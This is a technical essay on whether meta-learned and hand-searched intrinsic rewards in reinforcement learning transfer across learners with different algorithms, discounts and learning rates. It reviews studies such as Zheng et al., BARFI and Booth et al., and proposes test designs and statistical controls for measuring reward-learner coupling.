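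The best time to start this penalty depends on how fast the learner responds. In the two-action policy from before, suppose the agent chooses the good object with a probability of 0.9, and the reward for that choice then becomes 16 lower than for the other. At a learning rate of 0.5, the probability falls to 0.57 after two updates, close to an even choice. At 0.05, it falls only to 0.89. A penalty that starts two updates before the swap therefore prepares the fast learner well but has almost no effect on the slow one. If the penalty started early enough for the slow learner, the fast one would abandon the good object too soon and lose extrinsic reward.

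Some history-dependent rewards are less sensitive to how fast the agent learns. In Random ABC, the objects' values are random but stay fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. In the case Zheng and colleagues visualised, the learned reward first encouraged the agent to visit A, then whichever of A and C it had not yet visited, and finally the better of the two. Because this reward depends on what the agent has done, it can keep encouraging a slow learner to visit C until it gets there.

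The same could happen in Non-stationary ABC, because the reward network's input includes the agent's behaviour. The network might prolong the penalty for an agent that keeps choosing the old object. But the histories it was trained on all came from agents with a learning rate of 0.1, so it would have to extrapolate for a much slower or faster agent. The paper tested other learners by changing the action space or the algorithm, but only in Random ABC.

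### Inputs that describe the learner

Some reward networks take information about the learner directly as input. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) train a recurrent network that receives the state, the action, the extrinsic reward, its own previous output, and the probability that the policy assigned to the action.

The agents control a robot arm with four continuous action values, which the policy draws from normal distributions. Because the actions are continuous, the action "probability" given to the reward network is a density, and it depends on how widely the policy spreads its choices. If all four standard deviations halve, the density at the centre grows sixteenfold. The input therefore indicates how settled the policy is, and the network could use it to encourage exploration early in training and precision later without counting steps.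 But a new agent that starts with a narrower distribution would produce the same inputs as an agent well into its training. A deterministic policy has no density to supply, and a Q-learner with an exploration rate would supply probabilities on a different scale.

Pappalardo and colleagues treat the reward network as a second agent whose actions are the rewards it gives out, and train it with PPO to raise the inner learner's extrinsic return. They don't differentiate through the inner learner's updates, so the learner's learning rate and policy gradient don't appear in the outer loop's formula. The learned reward still depends on these settings because the return comes from one particular learner, but this dependence is harder to see than in LIRPG, where each setting appears in an identifiable term.

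| Setting of the inner learner | Zheng and colleagues, many lifetimes | Pappalardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy weights | New random draw each lifetime | New random draw each lifetime |
| Policy network | Convolutional layer, then 64 units | Two layers of 64 units |
| Update rule | Actor-critic with plain gradient ascent; Adam in one domain | PPO with Adam and normalised advantages |
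| Learning rate | 0.1; 0.001 with Adam | 0.0003 |
| Discount on intrinsic reward | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Training lifetime | 50 to 5,000 episodes | 8 episodes |

The eight episodes come from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with 500-step episodes. The agent doesn't observe the goal's position and has to work it out from interaction. During outer training, the score used a dense, hand-designed reward that tracks progress on the task, but the reward network received only a sparse success-or-failure signal. In the final tests, the dense reward was available only to the agents trained on it for comparison.

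In three tasks (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), new PPO agents succeeded more often with the learned reward than with the dense extrinsic reward. With the sparse signal alone, they made little or no progress. The learned reward worked just as well for 50 object or goal positions not used in training. On a harder benchmark with ten kinds of task for training and five new kinds for testing, agents succeeded considerably less often on the new kinds. These results come from three outer-loop seeds per benchmark.

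These experiments all test new tasks with a single configuration of PPO. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest that learning part of the training objective can apply to a broad range of agents, but they don't test this. Their configuration is also unusual because it collects only two batches of 2,000 steps and makes 64 passes over each in 16 minibatches, for a total of 2,048 gradient steps. A reward that suits this short, intensive training may not suit an agent that learns from millions of steps and reuses each of them only a few times.

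Zhang and colleagues connect the two networks in the other direction, from the reward to the policy. A linear map turns the weights of the reward network's last layer into the scale and offset in the policy's final layer. The gradient of extrinsic return reaches the reward network through this link, without passing back through any policy update. The method assumes that the link approximates how training on the reward would change the policy. In simulated control tasks, its final extrinsic reward, averaged over five runs, was higher than that of LIRPG or PPO alone.

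A new learner without that layer would receive only the rewards, and a separate penalty keeps the sum of those rewards close to the extrinsic reward over each stretch of experience. Much of the benefit might therefore come from the link and be lost when the rewards are transferred to a new learner. However, the paper derives this link for performance within a run, not for reuse.

### Correcting the algorithm's own errors

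An outer loop can also produce a reward that compensates for an error in the learner's update rule. The exact gradient of discounted return multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ. Most policy-gradient methods leave this factor out because they learn more from each sample without it. The resulting update is biased and can lead to a worse policy. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that the right reward can restore the exact gradient. The learner uses a discount of zero on this reward:

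$$r(s,a) = q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\frac{d^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

Here q is the current policy's expected extrinsic return after taking action a in state s. The denominator is the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes that action in that state, and the numerator counts the same visits but weights a visit at step t by γᵗ. They prove a similar result for learners that reuse data from an older policy without correcting for the difference. In that case, the denominator counts the older policy's visits.

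Every quantity in this reward depends on the current policy, so the correct reward changes whenever the policy does. The reward can also harm a learner that doesn't have the error. If the agent always reaches a state at step 50 and γ = 0.99, the ratio in the formula is 0.61, which supplies the missing weight. A learner that already includes γᵗ would apply that weight twice, weighting the state by 0.37 instead of 0.61.

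Using the reward with a different discount can be far worse. Suppose the only extrinsic reward is 1 for entering a goal, which ends the episode, and the policy is already optimal. Ignoring the visit ratio, the corrective reward next to the goal is 1 for entering and 0.98 for stepping away. A learner with a discount of zero compares only these two numbers, so it enters. A learner with a discount of 0.99 also counts later rewards. It can collect a total of about 98 by stepping away and back forever, so it never enters the goal.

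The proofs show that such corrective rewards exist, but not that an outer loop finds them in practice. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues mainly address a different question, whether their method, BARFI, can cope with misleading hand-written hints. BARFI learns how to weight the extrinsic reward and the hint, and adds a learned term of its own. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the best score is 500, one hint rewarded actions that disagreed with a good controller. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward plus this hint scored 9.0, while BARFI's agents scored 475.5. With a helpful hint, agents trained on the sum scored 498.9 and BARFI's scored 487.2.

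BARFI's inner learner was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. These scores are good evidence that the outer loop can reject misleading hints, but they don't separate that effect from the effect of correcting REINFORCE's bias, so it's unclear how strongly the learned rewards were adapted to REINFORCE's errors.

### Looking only a few updates ahead

Cutting the meta-gradient short also makes the reward depend on the learner's speed. In the longest domain used by Zheng and colleagues, a lifetime can include about 31,000 policy updates if every episode runs to its time limit, but the meta-gradient follows the reward's influence through only five. The lifetime value function helps account for the later consequences of actions taken during those five updates, such as finding out what an object is worth, but not for the reward's direct influence on the policy's weights beyond the fifth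 update.

Truncating the gradient matters when a reward's early and late effects conflict. A reward that makes the policy commit firmly to one action may raise extrinsic return over the next five updates, but if the task changes fifty updates later, that policy will be slow to adapt. The truncated gradient includes the early benefit directly but misses part of the later harm, so it can favour the wrong reward. Gupta and colleagues raise the same general concern about methods that follow only one or a few inner updates, citing a 2018 paper by Wu and colleagues on "short-horizon bias".

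The cut-off is a number of updates, so how much learning it covers depends on the learning rate. For small steps under plain gradient ascent, five updates at a rate of 0.1 move the policy about as far as fifty at 0.01. With the same N, the outer loop would therefore cover much less of the learning process when training through a learner with a low learning rate.

Truncation might have influenced the penalty in Non-stationary ABC. Five updates cover 20 steps, which is at least two episodes, and more if the agent walks straight to an object. The penalty appears on a similar timescale, a few episodes before the swap. But starting the penalty shortly before the swap may also be the best choice, since the agent loses extrinsic reward in every episode it spends away from the good object. Repeating the training with a larger N would help distinguish these explanations.

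BARFI avoids truncation by assuming that the inner learner trains until its policy stops changing. A small change to the reward then moves the final parameters θ* by

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -H^{-1}A$$

where H and A are the derivatives of the policy update with respect to the policy's parameters and the reward's parameters. The learning rate and the number of updates don't appear, so a reward learned this way should depend on them less. The policy network, the discount and the update rule still enter through H and A. The assumption also holds only approximately. In the experiments, the learner made 15 policy updates between changes to the reward, each time continuing from its previous policy. And if training can settle on several different policies, the learning rate may still decide which one the agent reaches.

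## How to test a reward on a different learner

A derivation can show where a learner's settings enter a reward, but it takes training runs to find out how much return a new learner loses because of them. The basic test has five steps:

1. Freeze the reward's parameters. A reward network with a memory, like that of Zheng and colleagues, still updates the memory, which starts empty in each new lifetime.
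2. Keep the task, or the distribution of tasks, that the outer loop used.
3. Change one property of the learner, for example its discount factor or the width of its network.
4. Train the changed learner from freshly drawn initial weights.
5. Score it by extrinsic return, over the same part of training that the outer loop scored.

Replacing actor-critic with Q-learning changes the update rule, how the agent explores and what its network represents, all at once. This is a fair test for someone who plans to make that switch, but it can't show which changes mattered.

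In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used the same steps for freezing, retraining and scoring on rewards learned from preferences between pairs of behaviours. They mention that someone might reuse a reward to train with a more powerful algorithm or a different architecture. In their robot-control experiments, though, they trained the new policies with the same algorithm as the old ones, so those experiments leave out step 3.

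### Gain, coupling gap and retained benefit

Let V(L, r) be the expected extrinsic return of learner L after training on reward r. Call the new learner N, the extrinsic reward r_ex, the source learner's reward r_S, and a reward learned through N itself r_N. For learned rewards, the coupling gap from earlier is V(N, r_N) − V(N, r_S). Two more measures use the extrinsic reward as a baseline:

$$\text{gain}(N,r) = V(N,r) - V(N,r_{ex})$$

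$$\text{retained benefit} = \frac{\text{gain}(N,r_S)}{\text{gain}(N,r_N)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N scores 40 when trained with the extrinsic reward, 55 with the source learner's reward and 70 with its own. The source learner's reward gives N 15 of a possible 30 points of gain, or half the benefit, and the coupling gap is 70 − 55 = 15. If N had scored 30 with the source learner's reward, the gain would be −10, and N would do better without that reward.

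Retained benefit is undefined when r_N brings no gain, as with a learner that is already optimal on the extrinsic reward. When the gain is small, the ratio is unstable. With scores of 40, 41 and 42, N again retains half, but an error of up to one point in the 40 could move the ratio anywhere between zero and two thirds. The ratio can also mislead when both rewards do harm. Scores of 40, 35 and 30 give a retained benefit of one half, although N would score higher with neither reward. It makes sense to report the scores in every case, and the ratio only when the gain from r_N is clearly positive.

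To decide whether to use a reward, it is enough to measure the gain, which doesn't require a new outer loop. The coupling gap and the retained benefit both require r_N. Zheng and colleagues' test with Q-learning compared the learned reward with the extrinsic one but didn't include a reward learned through Q-learning, so it measures only the gain.

Ideally, r_N comes from the same kind of outer loop as r_S, with the same reward network and search budget. A meta-gradient written for policy-gradient updates needs reworking for a Q-learner, so it may be easier to search for both rewards with a method that only needs scores, such as Metoyer's evolutionary search.

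### A table of rewards and learners

The full design learns a reward through every learner and trains every learner on every reward. The scores here are invented, and column B repeats the example above:

| Reward used in training | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| Learned through A | 70 | 55 | 66 |
| Learned through B | 52 | 70 | 67 |
| Learned through C | 50 | 54 | 68 |

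A strong diagonal, where each learner does much better on its own reward than on the others', is what coupling looks like. A and B show it clearly. A loses 18 points by using B's reward, and B loses 15 by using A's. The two losses add up to

$$\big[V(A,r_A)+V(B,r_B)\big]-\big[V(A,r_B)+V(B,r_A)\big] = 140-107 = 33$$

This calculation is useful because it cancels out differences in the rewards' general quality. If A's reward were ten points better for every learner, both brackets would rise by ten and the result would still be 33.

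In column C, no reward raises the score by more than 3. This isn't evidence of coupling, because C already scores 65 on the extrinsic reward and probably has little left to gain. Uniformly low scores, such as 20, 21, 20 and 22, wouldn't be evidence of coupling either, because C might then be too limited to use any reward.

Row C is harder to interpret. C's reward helps A and B much less than their own rewards do, which could be due to coupling. But C scores about the same whichever reward it trains on, so an outer loop that works through C gets little signal about which rewards are better and may have found a poor one.

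### Controls

A low score from a new learner should be compared with the score of a fresh copy of the source learner, trained from a new seed on the frozen reward. If the fresh copy also does badly, changing the learner wasn't the cause. In a method like LIRPG, the reward keeps changing while the policy learns, so the score recorded during the outer loop isn't a score for the final reward. The diagonal of the table should therefore contain only scores from fresh runs.

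Every reward also needs the same tuning effort. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a standard Q-learning program, DQN, looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm on a moon-landing task until they retuned DQN's settings for that task. Here, the outer loop trained r_N using N's learning rate, so that rate may suit r_N, and r_S can look worse than it should if nobody adjusts the rate for it. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying at least the same number of settings for every competitor and scoring the winning setting on new seeds.

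Tuning the learning rate separately for each reward changes what the test measures, because the coupling gap then excludes any dependence on the learning rate that retuning can repair. That suits a user who can retune, but a test of whether the learning rate causes coupling has to hold the rate fixed.

A learner with a small step size may barely respond to a reward that is otherwise fine, so a reward can seem not to transfer when only its scale is wrong for that learner. Trying each reward at 0.1, 1 and 10 times its original size guards against this mistake. These multipliers count as settings too, so three scales at two learning rates make six combinations, and the extrinsic reward should also be tested with six.

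Patterson and colleagues prefer to compare agents after the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes, because episodes can differ greatly in length. If one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100, comparing them by episode gives the first far more data. But in Non-stationary ABC the task changes after a fixed number of episodes, so two learners trained for equal steps may face different numbers of task changes. In that case it would be worth reporting the scores by episode too.

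A time limit on episodes can hide failures. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Patterson and colleagues found that one algorithm looked better and much less variable with a limit of 200 steps than with 10,000. A short limit would also make a learned reward look less harmful if it caused a new learner to delay finishing the task.

### Seeds for the outer loop and for the learner

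Chance enters twice. Different runs of the outer loop produce different rewards, and different training runs on the same reward produce different scores. With m outer-loop runs and n training runs on each resulting reward, the standard error of the average score satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{o}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{i}^2}{mn}$$

where σ_o is the spread between rewards and σ_i the spread between training runs on one reward. Suppose both are 10 points. Fifty training runs on a single reward give a standard error of 10.1, while five runs on each of ten rewards give 3.5 for the same number of training runs. Someone who treated the fifty runs on one reward as fifty independent results would report 1.4, about seven times too small. McKinney and colleagues used the ten-by-five design.

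These numbers apply to general claims about rewards learned through a particular learner. A user who only wants to know whether one finished reward helps needs many training runs but no further outer-loop runs.

Patterson and colleagues consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and even thirty can be too few when the scores are heavily skewed. In one of their examples, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and its confidence interval will then be misleadingly narrow.

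In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval around a method's average score was about ±40% of that average with three seeds and ±22% with five. At ±22%, a score of 70 is uncertain by about 15 points either way, as much as the coupling gap in the invented example. *CRAX* found little benefit from going past five seeds on most of its tasks, whereas *Position* (2024) called for at least 100 per algorithm and environment before trusting the intervals in its comparison of algorithms. The right number depends on how variable the scores are and how small a gap matters. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate it in advance. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, the usual formula gives about 28 independent runs per reward for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap.

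Pairing runs can reduce that number. The coupling gap compares the same learner on two rewards, so both runs in a pair can start from the same weights and draw the same tasks, and the analysis can use the difference between them. Patterson and colleagues advise giving the agent and the environment separate random number generators, because otherwise a change in one alters the random draws in the other. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, uses the same 50 seeds for all variants. It calculates intervals for its averages by bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the seeds and recording how much the average changes. If there are several outer-loop runs, the resampling should draw rewards first and then training runs for each reward, or it will ignore the variation between rewards.

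A table for three learners contains six coupling gaps, and the more gaps one checks, the more likely it is that one looks real by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so six gaps require 99.2% intervals instead of 95% ones. Testing only one gap, chosen in advance, makes the correction unnecessary.

The *interquartile mean* is a popular average that drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, but Patterson and colleagues warn that it can discard real failures. If the source learner's reward ruined one run in five for the new learner, all of those runs could fall in the discarded quarter. Anyone planning a single expensive training run will care about those failures, so the individual scores are worth reporting.

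### Why a distance between rewards can't replace retraining

All this training takes a lot of compute, but some methods compare two reward functions without any training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which treats two rewards as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive constant and adding potential-based shaping gives the other. For a move from state s to s′, the shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the state. Neither the scaling nor the shaping changes which policies are optimal. EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes the shaping. It then measures their correlation ρ over a sample of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2), a number between 0 and 1.

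*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards. For a given environment and discount, the distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. The paper proves that a STARC distance bounds, from above and below, the worst loss from following one reward's preferences when the other is the true reward. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with this kind of loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

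These guarantees compare finished policies, so they don't cover how long a learner takes to find a good policy or whether it finds one. For example, a corridor might have its goal 20 steps from the start, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and γ = 0.9. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero wanders at random until it first reaches the goal, which takes 420 steps on average. If the reward is shaped with Φ equal to the best achievable return from each state, every step towards the goal earns exactly 0 and every other step earns a negative reward. After one wrong move in a given state, the learner prefers the right one there, so without random exploration it reaches the goal in fewer than 60 steps. The two rewards are at distance zero under both EPIC and STARC, but a learner with a lifetime of 100 steps would reach the goal with the shaped reward and usually wouldn't with the original.

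Gleave and colleagues see a drawback in retraining: a learner may fail to optimise a good reward, which makes the reward look bad. That objection is fair for their purpose, which is to check whether a reward matches what people want. But in a coupling test, the learner's failure is part of what we are trying to measure.

Their distance did predict training results in a maze task. Two learned rewards at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward led to returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to −27 and −31. But those rewards were meant to copy the true reward. An intrinsic reward for a limited agent may have to differ greatly from the extrinsic reward to be useful, so its distance from the extrinsic reward is a poor guide to its value.

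A large distance between two intrinsic rewards doesn't guarantee a coupling gap either. Near the horizon where Sorg's learner switches from worms to fish, it earns about the same with rewards that rank the two foods in opposite orders.

Newer distances have the same limitation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still treats shaping as a difference to remove. EPIC and STARC are also hard to apply to a reward that depends on the agent's whole history, because they expect a reward that depends only on the current transition. One would have to count the history as part of the state, and then almost no state would occur twice.

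## What tests on different learners have found

The main direct test of a meta-learned reward on a new kind of learner comes from Zheng and colleagues' 2020 paper, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* They took a reward learned through actor-critic agents, used it to train agents with different actions or a different algorithm, and found it useful in every case. The strongest evidence against such transfer comes from a 2023 study of much simpler rewards, which people wrote by hand or a search picked from a fixed list.

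### From actor-critic to Q-learning

The 2020 test used Random ABC, the 5×5 room with three objects whose values stay fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. Each lifetime starts with a random value between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. The new agents differed from the source learner in one of three ways. Some had reversed controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. Others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. A third group used Q-learning.

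Zheng and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. They say their main comparison of rewards averaged 30 seeds, but not how many seeds the transfer tests used. The supplement lists the actor-critic agents' settings in detail but omits the Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate, discount and network. Anyone repeating the test would have to guess these, and it isn't clear how much else changed along with the algorithm.

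The task also makes it easy for a learned reward to produce a large gain. As a near-upper bound, Zheng and colleagues wrote a strategy by hand that goes to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and then always to the better of the two. Given the ranges of the values, it should average about 0.39 per episode. An agent that goes to C every time averages 0.25, so a reward that only led the agent to C would achieve nearly two thirds of that near-upper bound. A Q-learner trained on the extrinsic reward has to discover C's value within its lifetime, which is at most 500 steps because episodes last at most 10. The learned reward was trained over many earlier lifetimes, in which B was never worth visiting and C was never harmful. This knowledge about the tasks should help almost any learner that can act on it.

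So the test is evidence that the reward helps a new algorithm on one small task. The coupling gap remains unknown because the test did not include a reward learned through Q-learning. The original actor-critic agents' curve can't be used to measure the gap, since the two algorithms may learn at different speeds whatever the reward.

Switching from actor-critic to Q-learning, rather than the reverse, probably helped too. If a Q-learner keeps a table of estimates that all start at zero, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every estimate by ten and leaves its choices unchanged. Plain policy-gradient learners, such as the source learner in this domain, are sensitive to the reward's scale. The switch may therefore remove one way a reward can fail to fit, and the opposite switch would be a harder test. The reward network's output also passes through an arctangent, which keeps each reward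 between about −1.57 and 1.57. Over ten steps at a discount of 0.9, the intrinsic return can't exceed about 10 in either direction, so the Q-learner never received enormous rewards.

### Whether the reward network sees actions

The paper leaves unclear whether the reward network uses the agent's actions, which affects how much the reversed-controls result means. In the formal definition, the network's input is the agent's entire history, including every action. But when Zheng and colleagues explain why the reward works with new actions, they say that it responds to changes of state and not to actions. The published pseudocode doesn't settle the question, because it passes the agent's full history, including actions, to a function that runs the reward network, but omits the body of that function.

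If the reward network doesn't receive actions, a new agent with reversed controls should learn as well, on average, as the old one did. Its policy starts with random weights, so its four outputs are interchangeable and reversing the controls only relabels them. The result then follows from the set-up and isn't evidence about coupling. If the network does receive actions, the test can provide such evidence, because the network now receives the action for "left" together with a move to the right, which never happened during its training.

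The test with diagonal moves suggests that the reward network doesn't receive actions as input, because an input with four slots for the action would have no place for a fifth, although the designers could have left spare slots or encoded actions another way. Either way, a diagonal move changes the agent's row and column at once, so the network had to score transitions unlike any from its training. Diagonal moves also let the agent cross the room from corner to corner in four steps instead of eight. The reward still worked with both changes. But they only change what the agent can do in the room, so the test tells us little about a learner with a different update rule or learning rate.

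### "What" and "how"

Zheng and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between a reward, which captures "what" the agent should strive for, and a policy, which captures "how" to behave. Knowledge in a reward takes longer to affect behaviour, because the agent must first learn from it, but it should carry over better to other agents. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that rewards are the best place to store knowledge in general.

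Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer policies. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory over a whole lifetime. With the original controls, both did well from the first episodes because their agents could already move around. Agents trained from scratch on the learned reward eventually outperformed MAML and reached about the same level as RL², though RL² did better overall. With reversed controls, both policy methods did badly in Random ABC. The researchers couldn't apply either method to agents with extra actions or a different algorithm.

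This is good evidence that a transferred policy depends on what its actions used to do, but much weaker evidence that a reward is independent of the learner. The policies tested with reversed controls had already learned the original ones, while the agents trained on the learned reward started from scratch. If RL² had trained with controls that changed at random between lifetimes, it might have learned to work out the controls in each new lifetime.

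The distinction also seems less clear in Non-stationary ABC, where the learned reward penalises the good object shortly before two objects swap values. The object is still worth 1 to the designer at that point, so the penalty misstates what the agent should strive for and helps only by changing how the policy learns. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer in Random ABC, where their distinction fits well. Values don't swap there, and trying A, then C, then staying with the better one is a sensible strategy for nearly any learner. Giving the Non-stationary ABC reward to a Q-learner, or to an actor-critic agent with a tenth of the learning rate, would be a more demanding test.

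### Searching separately for each setting

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked whether a reward can be overfitted to a learner the way a model can be overfitted to its training data. They used a version of Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent receives an extrinsic reward of 1 for each step when it isn't hungry, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

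Each reward in this study consists of four numbers, one for every combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not thirsty, so it is far simpler than a neural network and has no memory. Booth and colleagues took the numbers from a list of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously encode the wrong task, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learners on each reward ten times, with different discounts and learning rates. They didn't use meta-gradients, but picking the reward with the highest extrinsic score for a particular learner is the same kind of exhaustive search that Singh and colleagues used, so the results are directly relevant to rewards found by search.

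The most useful numbers are in the appendix, where Booth and colleagues retrained the winning rewards 1,000 times each. This test comes close to measuring a coupling gap because it compares a learner's own best reward with the best reward for another setting. The scores below are total extrinsic reward over all 2,000 training episodes, in thousands. They are midpoints of 90% bounds that extend about 7,600 either way.

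| Q-learner in the test | Reward chosen for | Score with its own reward | Score with the other reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.5 | 98 | 60 | −39% |
| Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.8 | 98 | 81 | −17% |
| Discount 0.5 | Discount 0.99 | 99 | 101 | +2% |
| Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.99 | 88 | 107 | +22% |
| Learning rate 0.25 | Learning rate 0.05 | 77 | 54 | −30% |
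| Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | 98 | 87 | −11% |

Only the learning-rate rows show the pattern that coupling should produce, in which each learner does better with its own reward than with the other's. The losses from swapping the two rewards add up to about 34,000. The second- and third-best rewards for each learning rate also did worse at the other rate than that rate's own best reward, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky or unlucky choice of reward.

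The reward chosen at a discount of 0.99 did as well as the reward chosen at 0.5 when both were tested at 0.5, and clearly better than the reward chosen at 0.8 when both were tested at 0.8. An exact search can't produce a negative coupling gap like the one at 0.8, so the search there must have missed the best candidate. This is unsurprising, since it had to separate 5,196 rewards using ten noisy runs of each. The 17% loss in the second row may therefore reflect a poor choice of reward as much as a change of discount.

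The reward that transferred so well between discounts is the extrinsic reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. It gives −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every fed one, whether or not the agent is thirsty. Episodes always last 200 steps, so neither change affects which behaviour earns the most in total. The small penalty may help with exploration, as a slightly negative reward did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Even this reward lost 30% at the higher learning rate, where a reward that treats thirsty and non-thirsty states very differently worked better.

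### A good reward that stops working

At a discount of 0.99, the runner-up reward scored about 99,000, level with the winner. At 0.5, the same runner-up scored only 10,000, while the winner scored 101,000. A user could not have told from the two rewards' scores on the source learner which one was safe to pass on.

The runner-up's four reward values may explain why. It gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.1 when it is hungry but not thirsty, 1 when it is fed and thirsty, and 0.5 when it is fed and not thirsty. A hungry agent that drinks therefore gets a lower reward until it reaches the food. Suppose the food is five steps from the water, the shortest distance in a 6×6 grid, and thirst does not return. An agent that stays thirsty collects −0.05 per step, while one that drinks collects −0.1 per step for five steps and then 0.5 per step at the food.

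| Discount | Value of staying thirsty | Value of drinking and going to eat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | −5.00 | 47.06 |

At a discount of 0.5, an agent that maximises this reward has no reason to drink, so it never eats. At 0.8 it should still drink when the food is close, and the runner-up scored about 82,000 at that discount. This calculation is simplified, but it fits the pattern of the scores, and a user could do it before training. In this case, passing on the discount with the reward would have prevented the failure.

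### How common the problem is

Booth and colleagues also ranked all the rewards for each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. The correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discounts and was 0.11 between the two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.11 means that a reward that beats another at one learning rate has only about a 55% chance of beating it at the other.

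Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Many of the 5,196 rewards are presumably bad in every setting, and the order among bad rewards is mostly chance. The reported correlations don't include one between two separate batches of runs at the same setting, which would show how much of the disagreement is due to noise. Someone choosing a reward cares mainly about the top of the ranking, and the 1,000-run retests are better evidence for that. They show large losses for some rewards and none for others.

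Booth and colleagues had to compare different algorithms on a smaller scale. They took 107 rewards that experts had written during a user study and trained four kinds of learner on each: A2C, PPO, basic Q-learning and double DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning. The rankings for A2C and PPO, both actor-critic methods, had a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was 0.13 for PPO and Q-learning, and between −0.08 and −0.01 for the other four pairs.

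One of those pairs is A2C and Q-learning, at −0.08, so a reward's rank with one algorithm barely predicted its rank with the other. Zheng and colleagues made the same kind of switch. The two findings are compatible because a reward can help a Q-learner and still be far from the best choice for it, and rewards can change rank while all remaining useful.

Some rewards that work with one algorithm fail with another. One expert's reward scored 232,055 with double DQN over 5,000 episodes but 107 with A2C, which practically never ate. Because this was one of the most extreme differences among the 107 rewards, Booth and colleagues ran it another 30 times. The gap shrank, as expected when an extreme result is retested, but it remained large, with scores of about 139,000 for double DQN and 15,000 for A2C.

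The best of the 107 rewards differed between the two algorithms in five of the six pairs. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each reward had only ten runs and the 1,000-run retests covered only the discount and learning-rate experiments. For A2C and PPO, the best reward was the extrinsic reward itself, so neither gained anything from the experts' additions on this task. The task is therefore a poor test of retained benefit for those two algorithms.

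### What experts do

In the user study behind those 107 rewards, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the extrinsic reward alone, yet 97% of the participants changed it. Booth and colleagues report that 15 (68%) of the 22 participants whose work they could assess overfitted their reward.

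The figure depends heavily on the study's definition of overfitting. A reward counted as overfitted if another reward that the same person had tried beat it by more than 20,000 with at least one of three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm that person had chosen. Someone who submitted the worse of two rewards would count as having overfitted, even if that reward was worse for every learner. The study shows that experts often settle on a reward that other algorithms handle badly, but not that those rewards were especially good for the learners they were designed with, which would be needed to call them fitted.

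### Tuning the reward and the learner together

If the best reward depends on the learner's settings, it makes sense to search for both at once, as Booth and colleagues suggest. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, using four simulated tasks with PPO and SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that also encourages randomness in the policy. The rewards were hand-designed sums with three to seven adjustable weights.

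The researchers first mapped how PPO's settings interact with the weights in its reward in LunarLander, where a probe has to land quickly. Each map paired one setting, such as the discount or learning rate, with one weight, such as the penalty for tilting. They tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents on every combination, or 100,000 training runs per pair. The best value of one often depended on the other, but how strongly varied from pair to pair. These maps give more detail than swapping two rewards would, because they also cover values in between, but they are limited to one algorithm on one task.

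The maps are more informative about coupling than the tuning results that followed. Dierkes and colleagues compared a joint search with searches over only the reward or only the learner's settings. The joint search significantly improved on the baseline in half of the environments and was competitive in the others, with little extra computation. The largest benefits were in two hard tasks, a walking humanoid and a robot arm that wipes a table. But a joint search can beat a search over the reward alone without any coupling, for example if a better learning rate improves performance equally under every reward.

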